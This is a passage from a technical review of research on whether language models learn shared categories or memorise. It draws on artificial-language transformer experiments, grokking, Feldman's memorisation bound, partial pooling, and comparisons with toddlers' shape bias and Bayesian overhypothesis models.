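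A model can also represent a category in its embeddings without extending it to new combinations. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out what embeddings look like after very long training on a fixed text. The embeddings of contexts with the same set of possible next words end up pointing in the same direction, even if those words follow them at different frequencies. Small transformers, including one with a vocabulary of 104 words, came close to this prediction. An approximation from the same paper implies that in the fifty-word language two M words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.67, and an M word and a P word about −0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. A plot of the embeddings would clearly show the categories, but the model would still give unseen pairs a probability close to zero.

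All of this relies on different contexts sharing next words. In practice a long context rarely occurs twice, so training supplies only one next word for it. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tests whether categories can still form. In its task, each context contained a shade, a kind of shape and an identification number that made it unique, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The next token was one of eight labels, such as "red circle", which the model treated as unrelated symbols. After about 30 passes through the training data, transformers had similar representations for contexts that shared a colour or a shape. By 10,000 passes this similarity had weakened, and the models had moved towards keeping all the labels equally far apart, as the theory of the loss minimum predicts.

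The similarity probably came from parts of the contexts. "Dark red" and "light red" precede the same labels, so they receive similar updates even though no whole context repeats. The largest models showed the categories most clearly early on and then lost them most completely, which suggests that a lack of capacity did not produce the categories. It is still unknown whether the categories would fade in the same way if the model were trained only on fresh text.

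How long a model can generalise before it starts to memorise may depend on the amount of data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes training diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on an artificial grammar. With moderately large training sets, the models learned only the grammar's lowest-level rules before they began to memorise, but with larger sets they learned the whole grammar first. The two processes seem to overlap more in language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) concludes that most of the mechanisms for memorising form early in training, in parallel with generalisation. The claim that models learn structure first is therefore about a particular regularity and its exceptions, and a model may memorise a frequent passage long before it learns a rare construction.

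The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can also remove the advantage of strong patterns. The optimiser Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that all its singular values are roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with ordinary gradient descent. The network in the study translated four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, and was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With gradient descent it also gave correct answers for the other 35, whereas with the simplified Muon it learned the 14 perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

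A small transformer trained with the full version of Muon had similar trouble. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but failed to extend this to steps of −2. The same transformer succeeded when trained with gradient descent. These tasks are very small, and learning the strongest pattern first can also be harmful if that pattern is misleading. But the results show that a proof about gradient descent may not hold for models trained another way, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain gradient descent.

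### When good prediction requires memorising

In the fifty-word language, memorising only makes predictions of new text worse. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that for other kinds of data a learner has to memorise to predict well. He considered learners that assign labels to cases, and counted a label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on that case but would probably get it wrong after training on only the other cases.

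The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of case are common and many are rare. Some kinds will appear only once among a learner's n training examples. Such a kind may be so rare that it will hardly ever matter again, or it may make up about one in n of all cases and so be quite likely to appear in new data. A single example is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Because kinds with a frequency of around one in n together make up a substantial share of a long-tailed distribution, the learner does best to memorise every example that is the only one of its kind, including those that will turn out to be useless.

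Feldman's theorem states this as a lower bound:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ depends only on n and the distribution of frequencies. His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of case, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15 per cent, and that of a learner that does not fit these examples is about 7 percentage points higher.

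The theorem assumes that each case has one correct label and that the learner cannot work out the label of a rare kind of case from the rest of the data. The first assumption does not hold for next-token prediction, because many different words can follow the same context. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far results of this type extend to typical datasets.

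The second assumption fits some facts about words better than others. A learner can't infer from other English verbs that the past tense of "go" is "went", so a good predictor has to memorise it. By contrast, a learner who knows that the rare word "quern" is a noun can predict most of its grammar from other nouns. But if "quern" occurs only once in the training text, the learner has to remember its category from that one sentence. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the related argument that a model that has memorised rare items can then combine them in ways it has never seen.

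## Small models trained on artificial languages

Researchers can train transformers from scratch on invented languages to test whether gradient descent learns shared structure first. They know every sentence in the training text and the grammar that produced it. This removes a difficulty with Morris and colleagues' measure of memorisation, which needs a reference model to represent the general pattern in the data. In an artificial language, the grammar can be the reference, because researchers can calculate how many bits a learner who knows only the grammar would need to encode a sentence.

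### Smith's language with fifty words in each class

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on a version of Smith's MN/PQ language. Its vocabulary of 250 words has 50 in each of the classes M, N, P and Q, plus 50 filler words. Each of the 10,000 sequences has five tokens. Half contain only filler words, and the others each contain one MN or PQ pair among the fillers. A pair can start at any of four positions, so a model can't rely on absolute position. Each of the 5,000 permitted pairs occurs in exactly one sequence. The models trained on 80 per cent of the sequences, so on average an M word appeared in training with about 40 of its 50 permitted partners.

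The three models had embeddings of 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. To find out what a model had learned about a class, apart from its individual words, the researchers separately averaged the embeddings of all the M words and all the P words, and took 200 evenly spaced points on the line between the two averages. They inserted each point as an invented word among fillers in 128 different contexts. They then added up the probabilities that the model gave to all the N words as the next token, and did the same for the Q words.

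Early in training, all three models predicted N words after points near the M average and Q words after points near the P average, with a smooth change in between. The largest model reached this stage within 300 training steps, or fewer than three passes through the text. After 500,000 steps, or 4,000 passes, the pattern had weakened in the middle-sized model. In the largest model it had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared, so that the model no longer predicted an N word even after the exact average of the M words. The smallest model still had the pattern when its training ended, after only 40 passes.

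Wang and colleagues conclude that a category is a continuous region of the embedding space, and that early training shapes the whole space while later training changes only the areas around actual words. However, an exemplar theorist would also expect a smooth change from one class to the other, since a point near the M average resembles many M words and a point halfway along resembles both classes equally. The experiment provides better evidence about timing, because the models could generalise almost from the start to points that were not words, and the largest model lost this ability with long training.

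The researchers also tested real words, using sequences with held-out pairs. They measured the total probability of all the N words after an M word, not the probability of the particular N word missing from training, so a model that had memorised 40 partners and excluded the other ten would get a perfect score. The two larger models came close to a perfect score and then declined, which suggests that they went on to memorise more than pairs. Each training sequence had its own combination of fillers, so a model could have tied its predictions to whole sequences and become less certain when the fillers were new.

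### Memorisation measured against a known grammar

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues tested held-out combinations directly. The language has 60 words in six classes of ten. Each sentence has a core of five words, one from each of the classes A to E in that order, and a word from the sixth class, U, at the beginning or the end. There are 100,000 possible cores. The researchers chose 50,000 of them for training and combined each with all ten U words in both positions, which gave a million training sentences. They kept another 5,000 cores for the test.

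A model that knows nothing gives every token a probability of 1/60, so a sentence of six tokens takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that knows the grammar, but not which cores occurred in training, needs

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

where the 2 stands for the position of the U word and each of the six tens for the choice of a word within its class. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for the training sentences on average, it has memorised something about them.

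Half of the possible cores occurred in training, so a model that memorised them perfectly would need 19.93 bits for a training sentence, exactly one bit less than the grammar alone requires. Learning the grammar saves 14.51 bits. On new sentences, there is no limit to how many extra bits memorising can add. A model that had memorised the training cores and kept 1 per cent of its probability for all the others would save just under one bit on each familiar sentence, but would need 5.6 bits more than the grammar requires for each held-out sentence.

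In all three models, the number of bits fell towards 20.93 for familiar and held-out sentences together. The researchers also compared each of 512 held-out sentences with 1,024 familiar ones and calculated the percentage of familiar sentences that had a higher probability. At step 5,000 the average was close to 50 per cent, so the models had no preference for sentences they had seen. By then each core had occurred about 13 times on average, with different U words. When the contexts of the words overlapped fully in Reeder's experiments, people likewise showed no reliable preference for the strings they had heard.

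The models then diverged. After a million steps, or 128 passes through the training data, the smallest model still treated familiar and held-out sentences almost alike. The middle-sized model needed somewhat fewer bits than the grammar for familiar sentences and more than the grammar for held-out ones. The gap between the two was much wider in the largest model, mostly because it had come to assign such low probabilities to held-out sentences. The same pattern appeared in three runs with different training cores and starting weights.

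This language favours generalisation because a model gains little by memorising. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 cores had occurred in training, a model could have saved up to 6.6 bits per sentence by memorising them. Wang and colleagues report results for only one proportion, so their results don't show how sparse the data would have to be for a model to memorise before it generalised.

### Whether models memorise until they are full

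Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to a 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues, which they read as proposing that a model begins to generalise only once memorisation has filled its capacity. The paper's abstract invites this reading, since it states that models "memorize until their capacity fills", at which point "grokking" begins and unintended memorisation (the paper's name for the quantity its formula measures) decreases.

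But "until" here refers to the size of the dataset, not to training time. Morris and colleagues trained models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on increasingly large datasets and compared them after training. The models that generalised were those whose datasets were too large for them to store. This comparison can't show the order in which any one model learned. Wang and colleagues kept the data fixed and followed each model throughout training. The later version of the Morris paper, published at ICML 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*, repeats the claim about capacity, but its abstract omits the word "grokking", which refers to a delay during training.

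Both sets of results show the same outcome at the end of training. A model needs about 100,000 bits to record which of the 100,000 possible cores occurred in training, one bit for each core. The table compares this with a rough estimate of each model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Embedding dimensions | Parameters (estimated) | Estimated capacity | Familiar sentences more probable than a held-out one, late in training |
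|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,000 | 7,000 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| 32 | 30,000 | 110,000 bits | About 88% |
| 64 | 210,000 | 750,000 bits | Nearly 100% |

The smallest model lacked the capacity to store the list of cores and kept to the grammar. The middle-sized model had barely enough capacity and memorised part of the list, while the largest had plenty and memorised the most. Morris and colleagues' account would predict this ordering, but it leaves out the first part of training, when the largest model learned the grammar before it memorised the cores, despite its spare capacity.

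However, how much a model can memorise depends on how long and how well it is trained, so the figure of 3.6 bits is not fixed. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest single-layer transformer that could learn a given number of random facts perfectly. They showed each fact up to 40,000 times and searched for the best training settings. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the worse scaling in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning. Their result does not directly replace the older figure, because the number of embeddings grew with the number of facts and they count those parameters separately.

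Basareh and colleagues also trained transformers on facts that were partly deducible from other facts. For example, some relations were symmetric, so one fact implied another with the two entities swapped. The transformers needed less width to store the same number of these facts. The only test was recall of the training data, so the models must have used the regularity to save space.

### Grokking and model size

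Grokking is when a model starts getting new examples right long after it has learned to get its training examples right. Alethea Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 to describe small transformers learning modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A model that groks memorises first and generalises later, the reverse of the order in the MN/PQ language.

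In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime number and tested them on the other half. For each size, they measured how many training passes the model needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new divisions, and how many it needed to memorise random answers that contained as much information as the training set.

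Grokking began only at model sizes where memorising had become about as fast as finding the general solution. Smaller models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers still got new divisions right with no delay. Larger models did both faster, but the time for memorising fell more steeply, and it depended mainly on how much of a model's capacity the data would fill. By the formula that Song and Ye fitted, memorising takes about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if it would fill half.

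For each of ten primes, they predicted that consistent grokking would begin at the model size where the two times were equal. The predictions put the primes in almost the right order (a rank correlation of 0.988), but grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the prediction. The formulas also implied that no model would grok consistently with primes above about 168, which give more training data. This was roughly right. Some models still grokked consistently with 173, 181 and 191, but none did with 193, 197 or 199.

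On this account, a model generalises first if gradient descent reaches the general solution before the memorised one, even if the model could have memorised the data. Wang and colleagues' results fit this too. Their largest MN/PQ model learned the classes within a few hundred steps, while the damage from memorising took tens of thousands to appear. The tasks probably differ because of how much their items have in common. All M words have nearly the same partners, so what a model learns about one immediately helps with the others. Numbers in modular division don't fall into a few classes with the same answers, so a model has no equally easy pattern to learn first.

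This study estimated capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter, much lower than Morris and colleagues' 3.6. At that rate, the three models trained on the six-class language would have capacities of about 2,000, 24,000 and 160,000 bits. Only the largest could store the full list of cores, and the order of the models would stay the same.

Grokking also ends differently, because the model arrives at a general solution, whereas Wang and colleagues' larger models lost theirs. Part of the reason may be weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions that work with small weights. In one explanation of grokking that Song and Ye discuss, the general solution is slow to learn but needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay eventually moves the model to it. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, so it is unclear whether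 the classes would fade in a model trained with it, as large language models usually are.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

A model that generalises early may generalise too far. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), an earlier paper by Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, used a grammar with categories inside categories. Every sentence has words from the classes M, N, P and Q in that order, and a filler at one end. Classes N, P and Q each divide into halves, and a sentence's words from these classes must come from matching halves. P and Q divide further into quarters, which must also match. The model trained on 95 per cent of the sentences this grammar allows.

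After 24,000 steps, the embeddings of P words were separate from those of Q words, with no visible groups inside either class. Each class had split into halves by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000, although the two-dimensional plots of the embeddings may have hidden some earlier structure. A model that does not distinguish the two halves of P must predict the same Q words after both, including many that the language forbids. Saxe's network made a similar mistake when it temporarily predicted that a salmon could fly. Smith's participants seem to have stopped at a comparable stage, since they had learned the order of the classes but not which ones belonged together.

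When a transformer learns a pattern depends on more than the pattern's strength. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge* (2025), trained a minimal transformer on 92 three-word sentences about eight living things. For example, "robin can" continued with "fly", "move" or "grow", each a third of the time. The model first learned to use only the preceding word. After "can", it predicted what living things do and stopped predicting parts such as "wings", but it took little account of which living thing the sentence was about. It then learned, more slowly, to use the subject as well, making broad distinctions among the living things before finer ones.

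Jones and McClelland attribute the two phases to the paths that information takes through the network. Information about "can" reaches the output through two weight matrices, whereas information about "robin" passes through four, including two in the attention mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier words. They could remove most of the other components and still reproduce the course of learning. A model should therefore learn a category earlier if it is evident from adjacent words than if it depends on words further back. The task was simpler than predicting every word of a text, because the model received the subject and verb together and had to predict only the last word.

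### How far a model relies on similar contexts

In the MN/PQ language, all the words in a class behave identically. Real words share tendencies with similar words but also have habits of their own, and a good predictor has to use both. Statisticians call the standard solution adaptive partial pooling. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, gives the formula for a simple case:

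estimate = (n/v × own average + 1/b × group average) ÷ (n/v + 1/b)

Here n is the number of observations in the context, v is the variance among those observations, and b is the variance between the averages of the contexts in the group.

Suppose a word has followed a context in four out of five cases (80 per cent) and follows similar contexts 40 per cent of the time. If v is 0.25 and b is 0.05, the context's average and the group's average each have a weight of 20, so the estimate is 60 per cent. With 50 observations at the same rate, the context's average has ten times the weight of the group's, and the estimate rises to 76 per cent. If there are only five observations but the contexts in the group hardly differ, with b at 0.01, the group's average has five times the weight of the context's, and the estimate is 47 per cent. The estimate therefore uses both the particular context and its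 category, in proportions that depend on the number of observations and how much the contexts differ.

Kapatsinski tested whether a transformer behaves in this way. Every string in the artificial language has three tokens. The first is one of 110 invented tokens, the second is X or Y, and the third is A or B. Each invented token occurs only before X or only before Y, with ten tokens in one group and 100 in the other. For a typical first token, A has a probability of 27 per cent after X and 73 per cent after Y, but each first token shifts these odds by its own random amount. A few of the first tokens are common and most are rare. Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets of 1,000 strings and trained GPT-2 on each. GPT-2 had already been trained on internet text, but not on the invented tokens.

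After one pass through the strings, the model's predictions depended on X or Y and hardly at all on the first token. It then gradually learned to treat the first tokens differently. The model came closest to the true probabilities, which Kapatsinski had set, at the 11th pass. At that point it combined the two kinds of evidence in much the same way as a hierarchical regression, the statistical method that the formula comes from. Both relied more on the group when a context was rare or the group had many distinct members, and less when the group's members differed a lot from one another.

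The effect of the number of members is a new observation about regression as well, because the formula has no term for it. Linguists have found a similar effect in people, who extend a pattern more readily if it occurs with many different words.

The model relied less on the group as training continued. By the 40th pass, it no longer gave the group reliably more weight in rare contexts than in common ones, although the group still had some influence at the 50th. Its predictions also moved away from the true probabilities. Kapatsinski explains that each pass repeats the same observations while the model's confidence in them grows. After 40 passes, a context that occurs twice in the text has affected the weights 80 times, as if n in the formula were 80. In the abstract of the later published version, Kapatsinski calls the best point in training a "sweet spot" and describes the match with regression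 as qualitative. Even at its best, GPT-2 fitted the true probabilities less well than regression did.

Whether the later stage counts as a decline depends on how random language is. In Kapatsinski's language, each choice between A and B is random, so two observations are weak evidence. In real text, a long context may leave only one plausible continuation, in which case a model can safely rely on a single occurrence. Feldman makes a similar argument for memorising rare cases. In preliminary simulations that made the choice between A and B more predictable, GPT-2's accuracy was closer to the regression's, at about 93 per cent against 96, but training beyond about ten passes still made it worse.

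### Repeated text, tidy classes and familiar words

The training texts in these experiments are small and are repeated far more often than those of a large language model. The late loss of the MN/PQ classes came after hundreds or thousands of passes. A large model trained on most of its text only once or a few times may never reach that stage, except on passages that occur in many copies. The early results are more relevant to such a model, because the largest MN/PQ model learned the classes in fewer than three passes.

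The classes are also tidier than those of a real language. In Wang and colleagues' languages, each word belongs to only one class, whereas an English word such as "fish" can be both a noun and a verb. The members of a class all behave alike and are about equally common, and no word is so rare that a model sees it only once. Kapatsinski's language has rare words and differences between individual words, but each context still belongs to just one of two groups.

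The tests did not require the models to handle new words either. Every word in the held-out combinations had appeared in many other sentences. The points between the M and P averages come closest to invented words, but the researchers chose their positions in the embedding space, whereas a model given a new word in a sentence has to infer the word's class from that sentence. The tests also covered only classes that were present throughout training, so a model could pass them without any expectation about how a new class would be organised.

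## Tests of whether models learn what new categories will be like

A learner that expects new categories to be organised like familiar ones can learn a lot from a single example. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags, finds that some held only black marbles and others only white ones, and then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about the rest of its bag, but after the earlier bags it is reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in this one are black. That conclusion rests on an overhypothesis, the belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of a single colour.

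An overhypothesis of this kind does not predict the colour of any particular bag. If half the earlier bags were black and half were white, the new bag is equally likely to be either until someone draws a marble from it.

The same bags also support a narrower belief, that every bag is either all white or all black. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, suggest drawing a green marble from a new bag to tell the two beliefs apart. Someone who thinks that each bag holds a single colour will expect the rest of the bag to be green, while someone with the narrower belief won't know what to expect.

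### Teaching toddlers a shape bias

Most of the object names that young children learn first refer to things that are similar in shape but differ in colour and material, such as cups. By about age two, children who hear a new name for an unfamiliar object extend it more readily to things of the same shape than to things of the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias.

Linda Smith, Susan Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tried to teach the bias to children too young to have it. Once a week for seven weeks, eight 17-month-olds played with four pairs of objects, which the experimenter called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The two objects in each pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

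In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of these objects, said "This is a zup", and asked for another zup. The child chose from three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Children chose the shape match 88 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A week later they took the same test with unfamiliar objects and new names such as "teema", and chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time. Eight children without the training scored 36 and 34 per cent on the two tests. According to their parents, the trained children also learned about 41 new object names outside the laboratory during the study, and the untrained children about 14.

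A second experiment compared three kinds of training, again with eight children in each group.

| Training | Familiar categories: choices that fit the training | New categories: choices of the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Four names, each for one shape | 66% | 65% |
| The same objects without names | 62% | 32% |
| Four names, two for colours and two for textures | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned how their training categories were organised, but only the first made the second-order generalisation to new categories. To make it, children seem to have needed both names and a feature that organised all the categories in the same way. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the first group's result matched the main result of the earlier experiment.

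In all these tests, the experimenter first showed the child an object and named it, so no child had to guess the shape of a "teema" before seeing one.

### How much one example reveals

Kemp and colleagues turned Goodman's example into a statistical model. Each category has its own proportions of shapes, which depend on two parameters, β and α. β lists how common each shape is overall. When α is small, nearly all the members of a category share one shape, and as it grows, every category comes closer to having the same mixture of shapes as the whole collection. Each category's proportions are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αβ.

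The values of α and β make up the overhypothesis. Once a learner knows them, the standard formula for this distribution gives a prediction for the next member of a category:

probability of shape k = (nₖ + αβₖ) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of members the learner has seen and nₖ is the number of those with shape k. The overhypothesis has the same effect as α extra members with an average mixture of shapes, so when α is small, real examples soon outweigh it. With no examples, the formula reduces to βₖ. After one example, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

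(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

With ten equally common shapes, β is 0.1. After one example, the probability that the next member will have the same shape is 99.6 per cent if α is 0.005 and 61 per cent if α is 0.78.

The model has to infer α and β from the categories it has seen. After seeing ten all-black bags, ten all-white ones and one black marble from a new bag, it predicts that about 99 per cent of the marbles in the new bag are black. Kemp and colleagues compared this with a version in which α and β were fixed. That version predicts 75 per cent whatever the earlier bags contained, the value the formula gives for α = 1 and β = 0.5.

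They also worked out that if a learner can see only 64 marbles, it will learn the overhypothesis best by seeing two from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learns a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it cannot tell whether bags are uniform. This helps to explain why two objects per name were enough for the toddlers. It also means that a learner can become confident about the general pattern before it knows much about any single category.

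When Kemp and colleagues gave the model the objects from the toddler study, it preferred the shape match for both familiar and new categories. It did not reproduce the failure of the toddlers who were given no names, because it would learn equally well from unnamed objects as long as its input showed which ones belonged together.

The model also has a large advantage over a language model, because its input is already sorted into shapes, colours and textures. A language model has to discover from text alone that certain words form a set of alternatives.

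### Transformers trained on invented nouns

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether next-token prediction gives a transformer an overhypothesis about shape. The training texts consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" stands for a shape, "zeppo" for a colour and "frell" for a texture. All blickets are "mundi", but their colours and textures vary. Each text described 32 kinds of object, with 12 to 16 examples of each, using ten words each for shapes, colours and textures. Cacioli kept the nouns for eight more kinds out of the training texts.

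The text had eight versions. In the main one, shape was the stable feature of every kind. In a scrambled version, the stable feature differed from kind to kind, so there was no general pattern to learn. A third version had some kinds with a stable shape and others with a stable texture. Three versions removed some or all of the nouns, one inserted random feature words, and one equalised the frequencies of the feature words. Cacioli trained transformers with about 3.4, 10 and 25.6 million parameters on five random variants of each version, for a total of 120 runs. The hypotheses and analyses were preregistered.

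The test compared the probabilities that a model gave to two possible continuations of a sentence. For first-order generalisation, the sentence contained a familiar noun, and the continuations were that noun's own shape and another shape. The models scored 100 per cent. For second-order generalisation, the sentence contained one of the new nouns, and the continuations were the shape Cacioli had assigned to it and another shape. On the main text, the three sizes of model scored 51.8, 51.6 and 51.0 per cent, where chance was 50. On the scrambled text, they scored 53.0, 53.8 and 50.4. A further analysis established that the scores on the main text were within 10 percentage points of chance, but there were too few runs to establish that they were within 5. Training on more of the text did not improve the scores.

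Cacioli concluded that, under these conditions, next-token prediction leads a model to memorise exemplars but not to form an overhypothesis. Three other analyses seemed to support this.

The first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. A probe recovered the shape of a familiar noun from the sixth layer of the largest models 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent when Cacioli shuffled the shapes. The models had clearly stored the pairs of nouns and shapes, but the probes covered only familiar nouns, so they could not show what the models would predict for new ones.

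The second analysis looked at the most probable next token. In one of the five variants, this was the noun's own shape for 66 per cent of the first-order items. In the other four, it was a shape word about 65 per cent of the time, but never the right one. Cacioli suggests that the sentence pattern dominated the predictions. But if a wrong shape was so often the most probable token, the right shape should not have won every comparison with another shape. Perhaps the alternatives in the test were unusually easy to reject, or the two measures used different lists of right answers.

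The third analysis used the text in which some kinds had a stable texture. The models chose the right texture 98 to 100 per cent of the time when given the sentence pattern that went with those kinds, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time when given the noun alone. Cacioli infers that the models matched sentence templates and had not linked each noun to a type of category and its stable feature. Cacioli also mentions that the models may instead have preferred shape words by default, since most of the text was about kinds with a stable shape. In addition, the nouns had appeared within sentence patterns during training, so a noun on its own was an unfamiliar input.

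Relying on the sentence pattern is not in itself a failure to form an overhypothesis, because children also use the form of a sentence to decide which feature matters. *Word learning and the acquisition of syntactic--semantic overhypotheses* (2018) describes how children tend to interpret a new noun as naming a shape, but a new word placed before a noun as naming a colour.

### Why an ideal learner would also score 50 per cent

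Cacioli's second-order items used a noun that the model had never seen and gave no example of the thing it named, so nothing in the training text could indicate which of the ten shapes Cacioli had assigned to that noun.

Under Kemp's formula, a learner with no examples assigns each shape a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the value of α, so the ideal learner has to guess when an item's two shapes are equally common. Cacioli fitted Kemp's model to the training texts and reported the value of α for six of them. The table also shows the model's predictions for these values, assuming ten equally common shapes.

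| Training text | α | Choice between two shapes, no example | Chance that the next member has the same shape, after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable shape (main text) | 0.005 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Nouns in only a quarter of sentences | 0.007 | 50% | 99.4% |
| Some kinds with stable texture | 0.17 | 50% | 87% |
| Random feature words added | 0.17 | 50% | 87% |
| Scrambled | 0.78 | 50% | 61% |
| Equalised frequencies | 1.26 | 50% | 50% |

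The values of α show that the main text contains strong evidence for an overhypothesis about shape. Cacioli concludes from them that the models' failure reflects "a limitation of the learning algorithm" rather than a lack of evidence in the data, but that would follow only if the ideal learner could do better on the same items. Neither the ideal learner nor a toddler with a perfect shape bias could do better, and more data, larger models and more runs could not have raised the score. The main result therefore provides no evidence about whether the models had formed an overhypothesis.

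The same applies to the models' slight tendency to score 2 to 3 points higher when the training text contained more nouns. Cacioli calls this the closest thing to a positive result but considers it statistically fragile. Even a reliable difference could not have come from an expectation that kinds have stable shapes, because that expectation does not favour one shape over another.

### The test with one example

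Cacioli recognised that testing without examples was a limitation and also ran a test with an example. Before the question about a new noun, the model received a sentence such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the example was about a different new noun. Cacioli concluded that the example had only made the words of that sentence pattern more probable and had taught the model nothing about zulls in particular.

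This control works only if the model can tell the two nouns apart, and according to Cacioli's measurements, it barely could. The internal states produced by different new nouns had an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for familiar nouns. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the embeddings of familiar ones, their similarity fell to 0.735. The models originally represented "zull" and the other noun almost identically, so a model that had learned from the example that zulls are "sallo" would have made the same prediction about the other noun. The control therefore could not distinguish learning from priming.

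Cacioli attributes the similarity to embeddings that had never changed during training. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions usually point in unrelated directions, so unchanged embeddings alone would not make the nouns nearly identical. A more likely cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. In such a model, every training step makes tokens that never occur less probable by pushing their vectors in much the same direction.

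The ranks still provide some evidence against an overhypothesis. A model with α = 0.005 that could use the example would rank "sallo" first for both nouns, since it could not tell them apart. The average rank was above 4, far from first. It is unclear whether the models had no expectation about new nouns or had one but could not apply it to a word whose embedding carried no information. Cacioli concedes that even a model that had extracted the regularity could not have applied it to such words.

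Cacioli also concedes that the very regular sentence patterns may have encouraged shortcuts, and that models trained on more varied text might fail in another way or "might not fail at all". Cacioli also acknowledges that the models were small, that there were only five variants of each text, and that children learn about objects through sight, touch and conversation as well as language. But Cacioli still describes the absence of second-order generalisation as robust, and argues that the simplicity of the texts made the test conservative. That simplicity makes a negative result more convincing only if the test has an answer that a successful learner could find.

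### Supervised networks that learned a shape bias

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, used a second-order test that a network could pass. They described each object with 60 binary numbers, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. A network with 30 hidden units learned to name the objects, and all objects with the same name had the same shape.

In the test, the network received a new object and three possible matches, as the toddlers had. The shapes, colours and textures were all new. Feinman and Lake took the network's choice to be the match whose hidden-layer activity was most similar to that of the new object. An untrained network chose the shape match 35 per cent of the time. Networks trained on four categories with three examples each chose it 80 per cent of the time, and those trained on two categories with six examples each chose it 71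 per cent of the time.

Networks trained on images needed more data because they first had to learn to recognise shapes. They scored 75 per cent after training on eight categories with six examples each. For comparison, Feinman and Lake report that the image-recognition network in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had a shape bias of 0.68 after training on roughly 1,000 categories with 1,200 images each. The image networks could also learn a colour bias from fewer examples, so their design did not restrict them to shape.

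These networks learned an overhypothesis in a limited sense. To name the training objects, they had to respond to shape and could ignore colour and texture, and they treated new objects the same way. A new shape was a new pattern across 20 familiar input units, so the connections from those units already carried useful information about it. But in a language model, the embedding of a new word may have nothing in common with those of known words.

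Training also differed from next-token prediction. The network received one object at a time with its correct name, and had one output for each name in the training set. It did not have to learn which features belonged together or which sentences referred to the same kind of thing. It could not produce a new name, so Feinman and Lake measured the similarity between its internal states instead. Kemp and colleagues had criticised this measure in an earlier network study, because it is not the same as the probability that two objects belong to one category.

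The study shows that a small network trained by gradient descent can extend what it learned about old categories to new ones. It does not establish whether a network trained only to predict text can do the same.

### A fair test for a language model

A fair test of second-order generalisation needs an example of the new category. But the test would be too easy if it gave one example and then repeated Cacioli's choice between two shapes. After one example, Kemp's formula gives the shape in the example a higher probability than the other shape for any value of α. Even for the scrambled text, with α = 0.78, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the example's shape. A model that tends to repeat recent words would also pass.

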